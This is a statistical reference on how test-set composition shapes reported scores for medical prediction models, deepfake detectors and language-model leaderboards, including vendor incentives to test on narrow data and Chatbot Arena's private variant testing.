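Suppose a logistic regression model predicts disease from a single measurement, such as a blood test result, and each extra unit raises the log-odds of disease (the logarithm of the odds) by β at every hospital. If the measurement follows a bell curve among sick people and another among healthy people, both with standard deviation σ, then the averages of the two groups must differ by βσ².

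The difference between a random sick person's value and a random healthy person's also follows a bell curve, with an average of βσ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. The AUC is the share of that curve above zero, where the sick person has the higher value, so

AUC = Φ(βσ² / σ√2) = Φ(βσ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With β fixed at 1, only the spread of the patients changes the result.

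| Spread of the predictor (σ) | Distance between the averages of sick and healthy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |

Suppose a model is tested at a specialist centre, where all the patients are fairly ill, and at a general hospital, where patients range from barely unwell to dying. Even if the model estimates every patient's risk correctly at both, it ranks patients better at the general hospital because they differ more from each other. With this kind of variety, the heterogeneous test set produces the higher score, although heterogeneous data is usually expected to lower it.

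Epic's first sepsis model had low AUCs at hospitals where sepsis was frequent. The sepsis rate itself is unlikely to be the cause, because prevalence does not affect the AUC. These hospitals probably also have many other very sick patients, who resemble the ones with sepsis.

The formula also shows roughly how much case mix could explain. The new model's AUCs of 0.82 at Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth correspond to βσ of 1.3 and 2.0. If the model was equally correct at both, the spread at MetroHealth would have to be about one and a half times as wide, which seems possible for a hospital with so many short emergency visits. For case mix to explain the first model's fall from Epic's range to 0.63, the spread at Epic's development sites would have to be two to three times as wide as at Michigan. Case mix alone seems unlikely to produce so large a difference, and the change in the definition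 and timing of sepsis is a likelier cause of much of the gap.

Some of the lowest scores for Epic's other tools come from groups of unusually similar patients. The readmission model had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.76 on general inpatients at three Duke hospitals in North Carolina, but 0.51 on 467 Duke patients who were all receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. The end-of-life index had an AUC of 0.82 on 215,731 people aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 on two groups of cancer patients. Scores are not always lower in such groups. The deterioration index, for example, had an AUC of 0.80 at Michigan both for Covid patients and for everyone else.

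Other kinds of variety, such as a new scanner or an unfamiliar age group, still lower scores because the model never learned to handle them. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* mentions a fracture detector trained on younger patients that was much less specific on older ones.

### Test sets made of obvious cases

A tester can also widen the spread artificially, as in the classic form of spectrum bias, where a test set contains only people with advanced disease and healthy volunteers. The set looks varied because it runs from perfect health to severe illness, but it leaves out the people in between, whom doctors find hardest to diagnose.

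Suppose a product's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The average score is 0 for healthy volunteers, 1 for people with a similar but different illness, 1 for people with early disease and 3 for people with advanced disease. The same reasoning as before gives the AUC for each pairing.

| | Against healthy volunteers | Against people with a similar illness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | 0.98 | 0.92 |
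| Early disease | 0.76 | 0.50 |

A vendor that tests on advanced cases and volunteers can truthfully report an AUC of 0.98. At a clinic where half the people with the disease are in its early stage and half the people without it have a similar illness, the AUC is the average of the four cells, 0.79. The product can't tell early disease from the similar illness at all, and the vendor's test couldn't reveal this because it included neither group.

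A model also gets a high AUC at a general hospital with a naturally wide range of patients, and that score is a fair guide to its performance there because the hospital's future patients will be just as varied. The same is not true of a test set made up only of plainly ill and plainly well patients, because no hospital has only those patients.

External test data can also inflate an algorithm's score. Among the 86 algorithms that Yu and colleagues reviewed, the one whose score rose most was tested on a public collection of breast ultrasound images that contained very straightforward examples. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes their warning that readers might naively take such a rise as proof that an algorithm generalizes well. Yu and colleagues suggest that scores may also rise because images can carry markers or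 printed text that give away the diagnosis, much as lawyers' codes did on the tobacco companies' pages.

Reviewers can introduce a mild form of the same bias. Husarek and colleagues left the mildest grade of vertebral collapse out of their analysis because it looks too much like an unbroken vertebra. The choice is defensible, but a radiologist would most want help with those cases. Where they could compare the two kinds of study, the difference was small: sensitivity was 0.89 in studies that excluded certain patients and 0.85 in studies that took everyone.

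### Separating case mix from a failure to transfer

A model's AUC can drop at a new hospital because the patients there are more alike or because the model's predictions are wrong there. Statisticians have several ways to tell these causes apart, which matters because the hospital can correct wrong predictions by adjusting the model but can't make its patients more varied.

One way to separate the effect of case mix from that of wrong predictions is to estimate the AUC that the model would have at the new hospital if all its predicted risks were correct. A computer simulates whether each patient is sick, using the model's predicted risk as the probability, so a patient with a risk of 20 percent is marked as sick in about 20 percent of the runs. It calculates the AUC for each run and averages the results. Suppose that the developer reported an AUC of 0.92, the simulation gives 0.76 and the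 real AUC at the new hospital is 0.70. Of the total loss of 0.22, case mix accounts for 0.16 and wrong predictions for 0.06. The calculation needs each patient's predicted risk, so it can't be done if the vendor publishes only the AUC. Many imaging products give only a yes or no, or a score that isn't a probability.

A hospital can check calibration by grouping patients by predicted risk and counting how many in each group turn out to be sick. If 20 percent of the patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent are sick, and the other groups match as well, a low AUC reflects case mix. The hospital can also re-estimate the model's weights on some of its own patients and test the model on the rest. If the AUC rises clearly, the old weights were wrong for this hospital. If it hardly changes, the model's inputs don't separate these patients well. Rescaling the scores so that the risks are right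 on average never changes the AUC, because the patients stay in the same order.

A third technique measures how different the two populations are by training a second model to predict whether a patient came from the old hospital or the new one. If this model does no better than chance, the two groups are nearly alike on the traits it was given, and a good external score is little evidence of how the product would perform somewhere very different. If its predictions are almost perfect, a good score is much more impressive, and a bad one is harder to interpret.

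Researchers can also weight the new patients so that their mix matches the old one, then recalculate the AUC. Any remaining loss is not due to differences in the matched traits. For the new Epic model, this would mean giving more weight to Michigan's short emergency visits and less to its long stays, so that its patient mix resembles MetroHealth's. The method works only if both hospitals have some patients of every important kind, because weighting cannot make up for missing patients.

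## Deepfake detectors on deliberately difficult images

A hospital can weight a test to match its own patients because it knows who they are. Companies that sell deepfake detectors cannot do the same, because most deepfakes (images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI) circulate without labels. Researchers have therefore built test sets from suspicious material that people found online, or from images chosen because they were hard. Detectors usually score much lower on these sets than on older academic collections, but a hard test can also mislead buyers.

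### Fakes that had circulated online

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged in 2024 as possibly fake. The material came from posts flagged on X and from TrueMedia.org, a free nonprofit service where journalists and fact-checkers, and later anyone, could submit suspicious media. It covers 88 websites and 52 languages.

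Seven people labelled the media by tracing original sources, reading fact-checkers' articles and looking for signs of AI. They removed duplicates, items without a realistic face and anything they could not classify. People mostly submitted media that they could not judge by eye, so the set is probably harder than a random sample of online media.

Chandra and colleagues ran three free detectors for each medium and compared their AUCs with those on the datasets the detectors' developers used. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies.

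| Medium | Free detectors, older datasets (AUC) | Same detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 (AUC) | Best commercial model (AUC) | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.90 | 82% |

The researchers report that AUC fell by an average of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images, although their table gives about 41 percent for video. A detector whose AUC falls from 0.99 to 0.53 is barely better than guessing.

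The overview of NIST's 2026 *GenAI* evaluation gives a similar range, 45 to 50 percent, for current detection systems moving from academic tests to real use. In Chandra and colleagues' data, that range applies only to free detectors, and the best paid ones did much better.

Much of the fall came from outdated training data. After further training on 60 percent of the new set, the best free video detector's AUC on the rest rose from 0.63 to 0.82, and the best audio detector's rose from 0.58 to 0.92. Because the training and test data came from the same collection, the detectors may partly have learned features specific to that collection.

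### Commercial products and human analysts

No commercial model reached 90 percent accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues take as a lower bound for trained human analysts. They based this figure on a check in which the team's leader relabelled a tenth of the material and disagreed with the first label in 6.6 to 9 percent of cases. They did not compare analysts directly with the products.

Two labellers can make the same mistake, so their agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy. Most of their disagreements were about whether to call an item "unknown", and the test leaves those items out. They disagreed about real versus fake in at most 2.1 percent of cases, so 90 percent may be too low a bar. But the analysts could search the web for an item's source, while the products got only the file.

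The audio result probably overstates the products' accuracy. When the labellers could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. Some labels therefore depend on the kind of product being tested.

A vendor has since reported better scores. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their company BitMind's detector on Deepfake-Eval-2024 and got an AUC of 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on the videos. The comparison is across separate studies, between an April 2026 product and rivals from December 2024, so it does not show that BitMind leads today. The company's specialist model for videos of people scored 0.9985 on Celeb-DF v2, an older collection of celebrity face swaps. But Miyachi and Uys also report that their product caught only 24 percent of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024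 when the cut-off was set to flag 1 percent of real ones.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on 232 images and 173 videos from political incidents, most of them American. The best academic or government detector had an AUC of about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos, and paid products generally did better. The Hacker News (2025) reported that a detector from the identity-verification company Incode was 91.07 percent accurate on the images and 77.27 percent on the videos. If the video figure is plain accuracy, it must leave out some of the videos, because no whole number of correct answers out of 173 gives 77.27 percent. Chandra and colleagues left out files that a model failed to process, which helps a product that fails on hard files.

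### One hundred hard images

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) names the products tested and reports how many images each one gave an answer for. The six researchers work at the University of Beira Interior in Portugal and two institutions in India, and none lists an affiliation with a tested company.

They picked 79 fake and 21 real images by hand. The fakes belong to eight families:

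- live face swaps on webcams
- face swaps from online tools
- stills from text-to-video generators
- AI avatars
- fully synthetic pictures
- AI edits of real photographs
- images of unknown origin
- compressed frames from research datasets

The edited photographs are the hardest family because nearly all of each picture is genuine. Every system received the images under neutral file names so that the names could not reveal the answer.

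Deshmukh and colleagues ran 36 systems: 5 commercial services, 7 general-purpose vision-language models (chatbot models that accept images) and 24 open detectors. They ranked them by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the fakes caught (TP), real images cleared (TN), real images flagged (FP) and fakes missed (FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

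A perfect system scores 1, and one whose classifications are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. Accuracy would be a poor guide because a program that calls every image fake would be 79 percent accurate. The table shows ten of the systems, with counts calculated from the published rates.

| System | Type | Fakes caught (of 79) | Real images cleared (of 21) | Accuracy | MCC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
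| Neural Defend | commercial | 77 (one unanswered) | 18 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Reality Defender | commercial | 66 | 19 | 85% | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | vision-language | 41 | 20 | 61% | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | vision-language | 28 | 21 | 49% | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Hive | commercial | 24 | 21 | 45% | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| dima806 | open | 79 | 2 | 81% | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Sightengine | commercial | 20 | 21 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.70 |
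| DRCT | open | 28 | 19 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| TruthScan | commercial | 73 | 0 | 73% | −0.13 | 0.92 |
| GLM-5.2 | vision-language | 71 | 0 | 71% | −0.15 | 0.47 |

The commercial services had a median MCC of 0.29, compared with 0.20 for the vision-language models and 0.06 for the open detectors. But the commercial services ranked anywhere from first to 32nd, so a buyer could not assume that a paid product would be good.

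### Good ranking, bad verdicts

MCC is calculated from a system's verdicts, while AUC uses only its scores. The two measures mostly agree across the 36 systems, with a correlation of 0.86, but TruthScan has the highest AUC and a negative MCC. It flagged all 21 real photographs at the benchmark's cut-off of 0.5.

Its scores separated fakes from real photographs much better than its verdicts did. Six fakes scored below the cut-off, and therefore below every real photograph. Since the AUC was still 0.915, the other 73 fakes must have outscored the real photographs in about 99 percent of pairs. Some higher cut-off would have given at most 11 errors on the 100 images, fewer than Reality Defender's 15. That is a best case, because finding this cut-off requires knowing which images are fake. Hive and DRCT also rank images well, but a cut-off of 0.5 is too high for them and misses about two thirds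 of the fakes.

Neural Defend's reported AUC of 0.516 can't describe the scores behind its verdicts. If the verdicts come from the scores, the 77 fakes it flagged all outscored the 18 photographs it cleared. That puts at least 1,386 of the 1,638 pairs of a fake and a photograph in the right order, for an AUC of at least about 0.85. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude instead that Neural Defend makes excellent decisions from scores that barely separate the two classes. One possible explanation is that the company's score expresses confidence in the verdict, whether "real" or "fake", and the benchmark read it as the probability of a fake.

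### A mix that no user has

The researchers chose a mix of 79 percent fakes, which few users are likely to see. The weighted average from the start of this reference shows how three of the services would score if only 1 percent of images were fake and they still caught fakes and cleared real images at the same rates.

| Service | Accuracy at 79% fake | Accuracy at 1% fake | MCC at 79% fake | MCC at 1% fake |
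|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 96.0 | 85.8 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Reality Defender | 85.0 | 90.4 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Hive | 45.0 | 99.3 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When nearly all the images are real, the detectors' ranking reverses on both measures, because false alarms then matter most. A program cannot score well on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) by always answering "fake", but the score still depends on the proportions of real and fake images.

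The figures for 1 percent are uncertain because they are based on 21 real photographs. Neural Defend wrongly flagged three of them, so its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 36 percent. Hive flagged none, so its rate could plausibly be as high as about 13 percent. The two products could have the same rate, in which case Neural Defend would be the better product on either mix.

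A buyer can avoid the problem by testing the products on its own material. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* recommends this for two audio detectors that performed about equally well, and suggests checking whether each vendor lets customers adjust the sensitivity.

### Eight points either way

If a product gets 80 of 100 images right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The usual 95 percent margin is about 8 points, so the true rate on such images could plausibly be from 72 to 88 percent. At the same accuracy on the 1,975 images of Deepfake-Eval-2024, the margin would be under 2 points.

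Testing two products on the same images reduces the uncertainty about the gap between them. If product A gets 84 of 100 images right and product B gets 76 of a different 100, the margin of error on the 8-point gap is about 11 points, so the gap could easily be chance. If both are tested on the same 100 images, only the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. Suppose A alone is right on nine images and B alone on one. If the products were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur about 2 percent of the time. If the split were 16 to 8, the gap would still be 8 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 percent of the time. A tester therefore needs the result for each image as well as the totals.

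Deshmukh and colleagues ran no such tests and give no margins. They point out that 36 systems make 630 pairs. With a 5 percent threshold, about 31 of those pairs would look different by chance even if all the systems were equally good.

Their totals are still enough to assess some comparisons. Hive caught four more fakes than Sightengine, and neither flagged a real photograph as fake. Even if they disagreed on only those four images, chance would produce a 4–0 split, either way, one time in eight, so the benchmark can't show which is better. Chance would produce a lead as large as Neural Defend's over Reality Defender at most about 3 percent of the time, whichever images each got wrong.

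These calculations treat the images as independent, but the 79 fakes come from only 21 sources, so the real margins are probably wider, as with Qiu's mathematics templates.

### What a vendor may fairly object to

A vendor with a poor result could first object to the size of the images. Of the 100 images, 78 measure at most 256 pixels on the longer side. The images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 are typically around 1,024 pixels wide, and 87 percent of the images Lin and colleagues collected were 480p or 720p. Deshmukh and colleagues count small size as part of the difficulty, but their images seem to be smaller than those people usually see online. They published the results for each image, so a vendor can recalculate its score on the 22 larger ones, although the margin of error on a score of 80 percent would then be about 17 percentage points.

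The 0.5 cut-off is also open to dispute. The paper describes it as the one products ship with, but a company may recommend another value or let each customer set one. The researchers can reply that many customers will never change the cut-off, and that they report AUC for those who do. They also propose testing adjusted cut-offs in future work. Reporting AUC doesn't help Neural Defend, whose AUC looks like the result of an error in converting its scores.

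A vendor might also say that the test measures a different task from the one its product performs. The documentation that the paper cites for Hive and Sightengine concerns AI-generated images, while many of the fakes are real photographs with a new face or a small edit. A customer who wants to catch every kind of fake may not care about the distinction, but separate scores for each family would show whether a product fails on the fakes it is meant to detect or on other kinds. The paper describes plans for this analysis, but with 79 fakes in eight families, each score would rest on about ten images.

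Deshmukh and Deshmukh (2026) describe the image set in *VendorBench-100* as a diagnostic stress test that does not estimate accuracy in everyday use, which is a good defence against the charge that the images are unrepresentative. They also acknowledge that they ran each system only once and that the origin of 6 of the 21 groups of fakes is partly or wholly unverified. A vendor that wants to check a disputed label has to request the images from them, and they review each request and allow only non-commercial research and benchmarking.

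## What vendors gain by testing on narrow data

A company that objects to an outsider's test can publish its own and choose the data, and narrow data usually gives it a higher score. The two invented vendors from the start of this reference show how strong that incentive is. Vendor A gets 98 percent of easy cases right and 60 percent of hard ones, while vendor B gets 96 and 80 percent. On a varied test, half easy and half hard, A scores 79 percent and B scores 88.

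Suppose buyers see one published score per vendor, and a vendor sells more the more its score exceeds its rival's. Each vendor can publish its score on either narrow or varied test data.

| | B prints its narrow score | B prints its varied score |
|---|---|---|
| A prints its narrow score | 98 to 96, A leads by 2 | 98 to 88, A leads by 10 |
| A prints its varied score | 79 to 96, B leads by 17 | 79 to 88, B leads by 9 |

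Whatever B reports, A gains 19 points by testing on narrow data, which turns a loss into a win. Once A has published its score of 98, B can't win. B trails by 2 points if it reports its narrow score and by 10 if it reports its varied score, which would lose it more sales. Both vendors therefore test on easy cases, and A leads by 2 points. A buyer who chooses A because of that lead gets the worse product if more than about 9 percent of the buyer's cases are hard.

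When every vendor tests on narrow data, A's score rises by 19 points and B's by only 8, so A still gains 11 points on B. The vendor whose product copes worst with hard cases gains the most. B would benefit from an agreement that everyone test on varied data, but A would refuse to sign it. Vendors also save money by testing on narrow data, because varied data is expensive to collect. AppTek had to hire 156 people to record 14 accents.

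A game in *Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a family of English-French language models, covers a related choice, which is how much benchmark data a developer mixes into its training. If c is the developer's own level of contamination and c̄ the average level of its rivals, its payoff is

m(c − c̄) − γ − αc − βp(c)

The first term is the gain in relative score. The others are deductions: a fixed amount γ for contaminating at all, an amount α for the harm to the model's general ability, and a penalty β multiplied by the chance p(c) of getting caught. The rivals' average shifts the payoff up or down but doesn't change which c is best, so each developer's decision doesn't depend on the others. If all of them contaminate equally, the relative gain is zero and the deductions still apply.

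A company that merely tests on narrow data avoids most of those drawbacks. Its product is no worse, and it breaks no rule if it describes the test honestly.

### Why sceptical buyers don't force the truth out

Buyers in the table take the printed score at face value. Economists have long argued that sensible buyers would not, and that a seller who can prove its claims will end up revealing everything. The usual references are Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*.

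Suppose three vendors get 80, 70 and 60 percent of hard cases right, and buyers know each vendor has measured this. If all three stay silent, buyers assume the average, 70, for each, so the vendor with 80 publishes its score. Buyers then assume an average of 65 for the other two, so the vendor with 70 publishes too. Buyers then know that the remaining vendor has the 60.

In Milgrom's version, a salesman holds several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but may not lie. Buyers assume the worst about whatever he leaves out, so he gains nothing by concealing it. Milgrom points out that for this to hold, buyers must be able to check a statement like "I have reported everything I know."

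Buyers of AI products can't check that. A missing score for hard cases may mean that the vendor got a bad result or that it never ran the test, as Workado never tested its detector on marketing copy. Suppose that vendors' accuracy on hard cases is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent, and that buyers know what share of vendors never measured it but not which ones. A vendor with a score publishes it only if it is higher than the accuracy buyers assume for vendors that publish none. Buyers assume the average across those vendors, which include both the ones with no score and the ones hiding one. Setting the lowest published score equal to that average gives the following.

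| Vendors that never ran the test | Accuracy that buyers assume for a silent vendor | Vendors with a score that hide it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0% |
| 10% | 59.6 | 24% |
| 50% | 66.6 | 41% |
| 90% | 69.5 | 49% |

If half of all vendors never ran the test, vendor A does better by hiding its score of 60, because buyers then estimate it at 66.6. If only a tenth never ran it, A does better by publishing. Hiding a score therefore helps a vendor most when few vendors test on hard cases. A vendor that expects a bad result can also skip the test, and then its silence doesn't hide a result.

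Scepticism still gives buyers some protection. With half the vendors untested, a sceptical buyer with half hard cases would estimate A's overall accuracy at 82 percent, compare it with B's published 88, and correctly choose B. The main harm comes from buyers who compare only A's 98 with B's 88.

Milgrom also considers buyers who, like most readers of a home page, can take in only a few facts. If a salesman can report only k of his observations, there is an equilibrium in which he always reports the k most favourable. Buyers know this and assume that everything he left out is no better than the worst he reported.

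### When a selected score still informs

A buyer who knows that a result is the best of several can sometimes learn more from it than from a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a buyer who sees a single random measurement of a product's quality with one who sees only the highest of the seller's k measurements.

Reporting the highest of k results pushes the figure up, but a buyer who knows k can subtract the expected increase. The usefulness of the highest result then depends on how much it varies by luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 27 results varies only about half as much as a single measurement, so it is the better guide. If the errors are exponential, meaning large overestimates are fairly common, it varies about 27 percent more and is the worse guide. Some examiners already rely on selection, as in a French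 competition for teaching posts where candidates draw two subjects at random and present the one they prefer.

Other kinds of selection do harm even when errors follow a bell curve. Di Tillio and colleagues show that a buyer learns less if they see only results above some cut-off, as happens when a seller repeats a test until it passes a fixed mark.

Their favourable result also holds only if every measurement is a noisy reading of the same quality. Vendor A's accuracy on easy cases is a different quantity from its accuracy on hard ones, so no correction for selection would turn the 98 into the 60. The theory fits a company that picks the best of many similar tests much better than one that leaves out a whole stratum. It also assumes that buyers know k or can guess it, but in the best-documented case in AI, outsiders didn't.

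### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, people type a question, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

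*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that providers could test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names and then publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants this way, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta tested another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that read images. The conference version of the paper reports that one of the 27 variants was made public, in second place.

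If all 27 variants were equally good, each score would still differ from the true value by chance, and each variant would have a 2.3 percent chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46 percent. On average, the highest score would be 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The standard error of a score based on n votes against evenly matched opponents is about 347/√n points, or 7.8 points for 2,000 votes.

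| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess in points after 2,000 votes each | Excess after 2,000 more votes on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 | 6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 | 8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17 | 9 |

The numbers in the last column are smaller because selection does not bias the votes that arrive after the choice. When those votes make up half of the total, they halve the excess.

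Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's operators reply in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary chance. They are right, since two copies with such margins would differ by about 12 points on average. But a provider that can withdraw the lower score still benefits from the difference.

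The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena objects that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 for that case, so LMArena's figure is about right for luck alone. A larger gain requires variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a bigger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097. If such a gap is real, choosing the better version isn't deceptive, and LMArena says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

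On a fixed set of questions, luck gives a smaller advantage because sibling models tend to get the same questions right. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the best score's average excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.56, the best of 27 scores is on average about 1.3 standard errors too high, compared with 2.0 if the scores were uncorrelated.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, work out how to correct for hidden variants when only the published lead is visible. Under a range of plausible correlations, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. A lead would then have to be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors to count as significant, compared with 1.6 for a model tested once. They applied their method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another public leaderboard and found that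 only three leads were significant even before any correction. Hidden variants therefore hardly matter for most close rankings, because the published lead is already too small to be significant.

### Tuning the product to the test

Collecting new votes removes luck from a model's score, but not the advantage it gains when its developer has trained it to please these particular voters. The company is then narrowing its product to fit the test, rather than choosing a narrow test that suits its product. Access to the test's data makes this easier.

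Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of the data from the site's contests and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7 percent. On the busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34 percent of contests. The figure for the small company Reka never exceeded 3.3 percent. One month's questions are useful for the next month's test, since 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

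LMArena answers that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because users prefer that. It also says that open models account for 40.9 percent of the contests and that the paper reported only 8.8 percent. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models, at 8.9 percent, separately from those with downloadable weights. Together, the two groups account for 38.6 percent.

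To measure how much the site's data helped, the researchers trained one small model three times, varying only the share of training examples that came from the site. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from the site's users, and another language model judged the answers.

| Share of training data from the site | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on MMLU |
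|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model won more than twice as often on questions of the kind the site uses but didn't improve on the exam questions of MMLU. LMArena objects that the test used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, whereas people vote on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that results on the set have a 98.6 percent correlation with the site's rankings. But that correlation is for models in general and may not hold for one trained on other questions from the same site. The experiment is good evidence that site data helps on questions like the site's, but weaker evidence of how many places a provider would gain in the rankings.

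Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, it marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it now lists the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had also asked it to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena still lets providers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before it has a stable score, and it still gives them conversation data from those tests. Waiting for new votes removes most of the luck from the scores, but providers can still tune their models for Arena.

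### Reputation, trials and regulators

The prospect of future sales can give vendors a reason to test honestly. In Klein and Leffler's 1981 model, which *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) sets out to simplify, sellers keep quality high because they expect profitable future sales and would lose them if quality fell. By the same reasoning, a flattering test is not worthwhile if buyers are likely to find out and the lost sales outweigh those the test brings in.

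Meta's handling of the Llama 4 benchmarks hurt the company. Its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Outsiders had noticed the problem almost at once. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the team, according to VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*.

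Thousands of people try a famous language model within days of its release, but a small detector company's customers can't tell which AI texts the detector missed, so the company's reputation may never suffer. Vendors are therefore least likely to be caught testing on narrow data when buyers most need to trust their scores.

Buyers can also run their own trial, which needn't be large. About 260 cases with known answers, half of them hard, would be enough to detect the nine-point gap between A and B four times out of five, and fewer would do if the two products tend to fail on the same cases. Establishing the right answers is the expensive part. A hospital, for example, would have to screen thousands of X-rays to find enough cancers.

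Regulators add some pressure. For example, the FTC required Workado to keep evidence that its test data suit the product's expected uses. But regulators act slowly and on one company at a time.

### Terms that forbid publishing a benchmark

A buyer who has run such a trial may not be allowed to publish the results, because some software contracts forbid it. Database companies introduced these terms in the 1980s. They are known as DeWitt clauses, after the computer scientist David DeWitt, whose published tests had made Oracle's database look slow. AssemblyAI left companies whose contracts have similar terms out of its speech comparison.

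A ban on sharing test results means every buyer has to repeat the same few hundred cases. It also blocks independent leaderboards and the random inspections that Komiyama and Maehara propose.

Vendors have a reasonable argument for these terms, which is that outsiders run bad tests. Rivals in the speech comparisons tested old versions at default settings, and one deepfake detector may have lost most of its AUC because its score was misread. Instead of forbidding publication, a contract could require testers to publish the product version, settings and individual results, and to give the vendor a chance to respond.

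Grossman and Milgrom's argument works better for a ban than for an undisclosed test, because anyone who reads the contract can see the ban. If buyers treated such a clause as a sign of bad results, vendors with good products would drop it first, and keeping it would look worse each time another company dropped it.

### Common tests, hidden questions and separate scores

When all vendors are compared on the same test, A no longer has the choice in the table at the start of this section and can decide only whether to take part. Buyers can interpret A's absence more easily than an unpublished score, because they know that the test exists and that A could have taken it. This restores much of what Milgrom's argument needs, provided that buyers check which vendors are missing.

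The questions have to be secret, or vendors will train on them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) recommends hiding the questions and answers while publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. Its examples to follow are the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and NIST's tests of face recognition software, in which the agency runs every company's product on images the companies never see. Questions are harder to keep secret when a language model runs on the vendor's own computers, because the tester has to send the vendor every question.

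Hidden tests also create a problem of trust. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a high score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, that OpenAI and the benchmark's developer had kept this secret until the announcement, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not check whether it kept that promise. A hidden test can be less trustworthy than a public one if its owner depends on a company being tested.

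Luck inflates a leaderboard's top score equally whether the test questions are public or private. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far the top score exceeds the winner's true ability because the winner is the luckiest of several close rivals. Across 14 benchmarks, the excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. In the paper's snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, it was 0.9 points for two leaders tied at 79.2 percent, more than the 0.8 points by which a new record typically beat the old one in 2025. Thirteen of the 173 entries were too close to separate. The excess comes from the limited number of questions, so the remedy is to use more questions or a fresh set for the final comparison.

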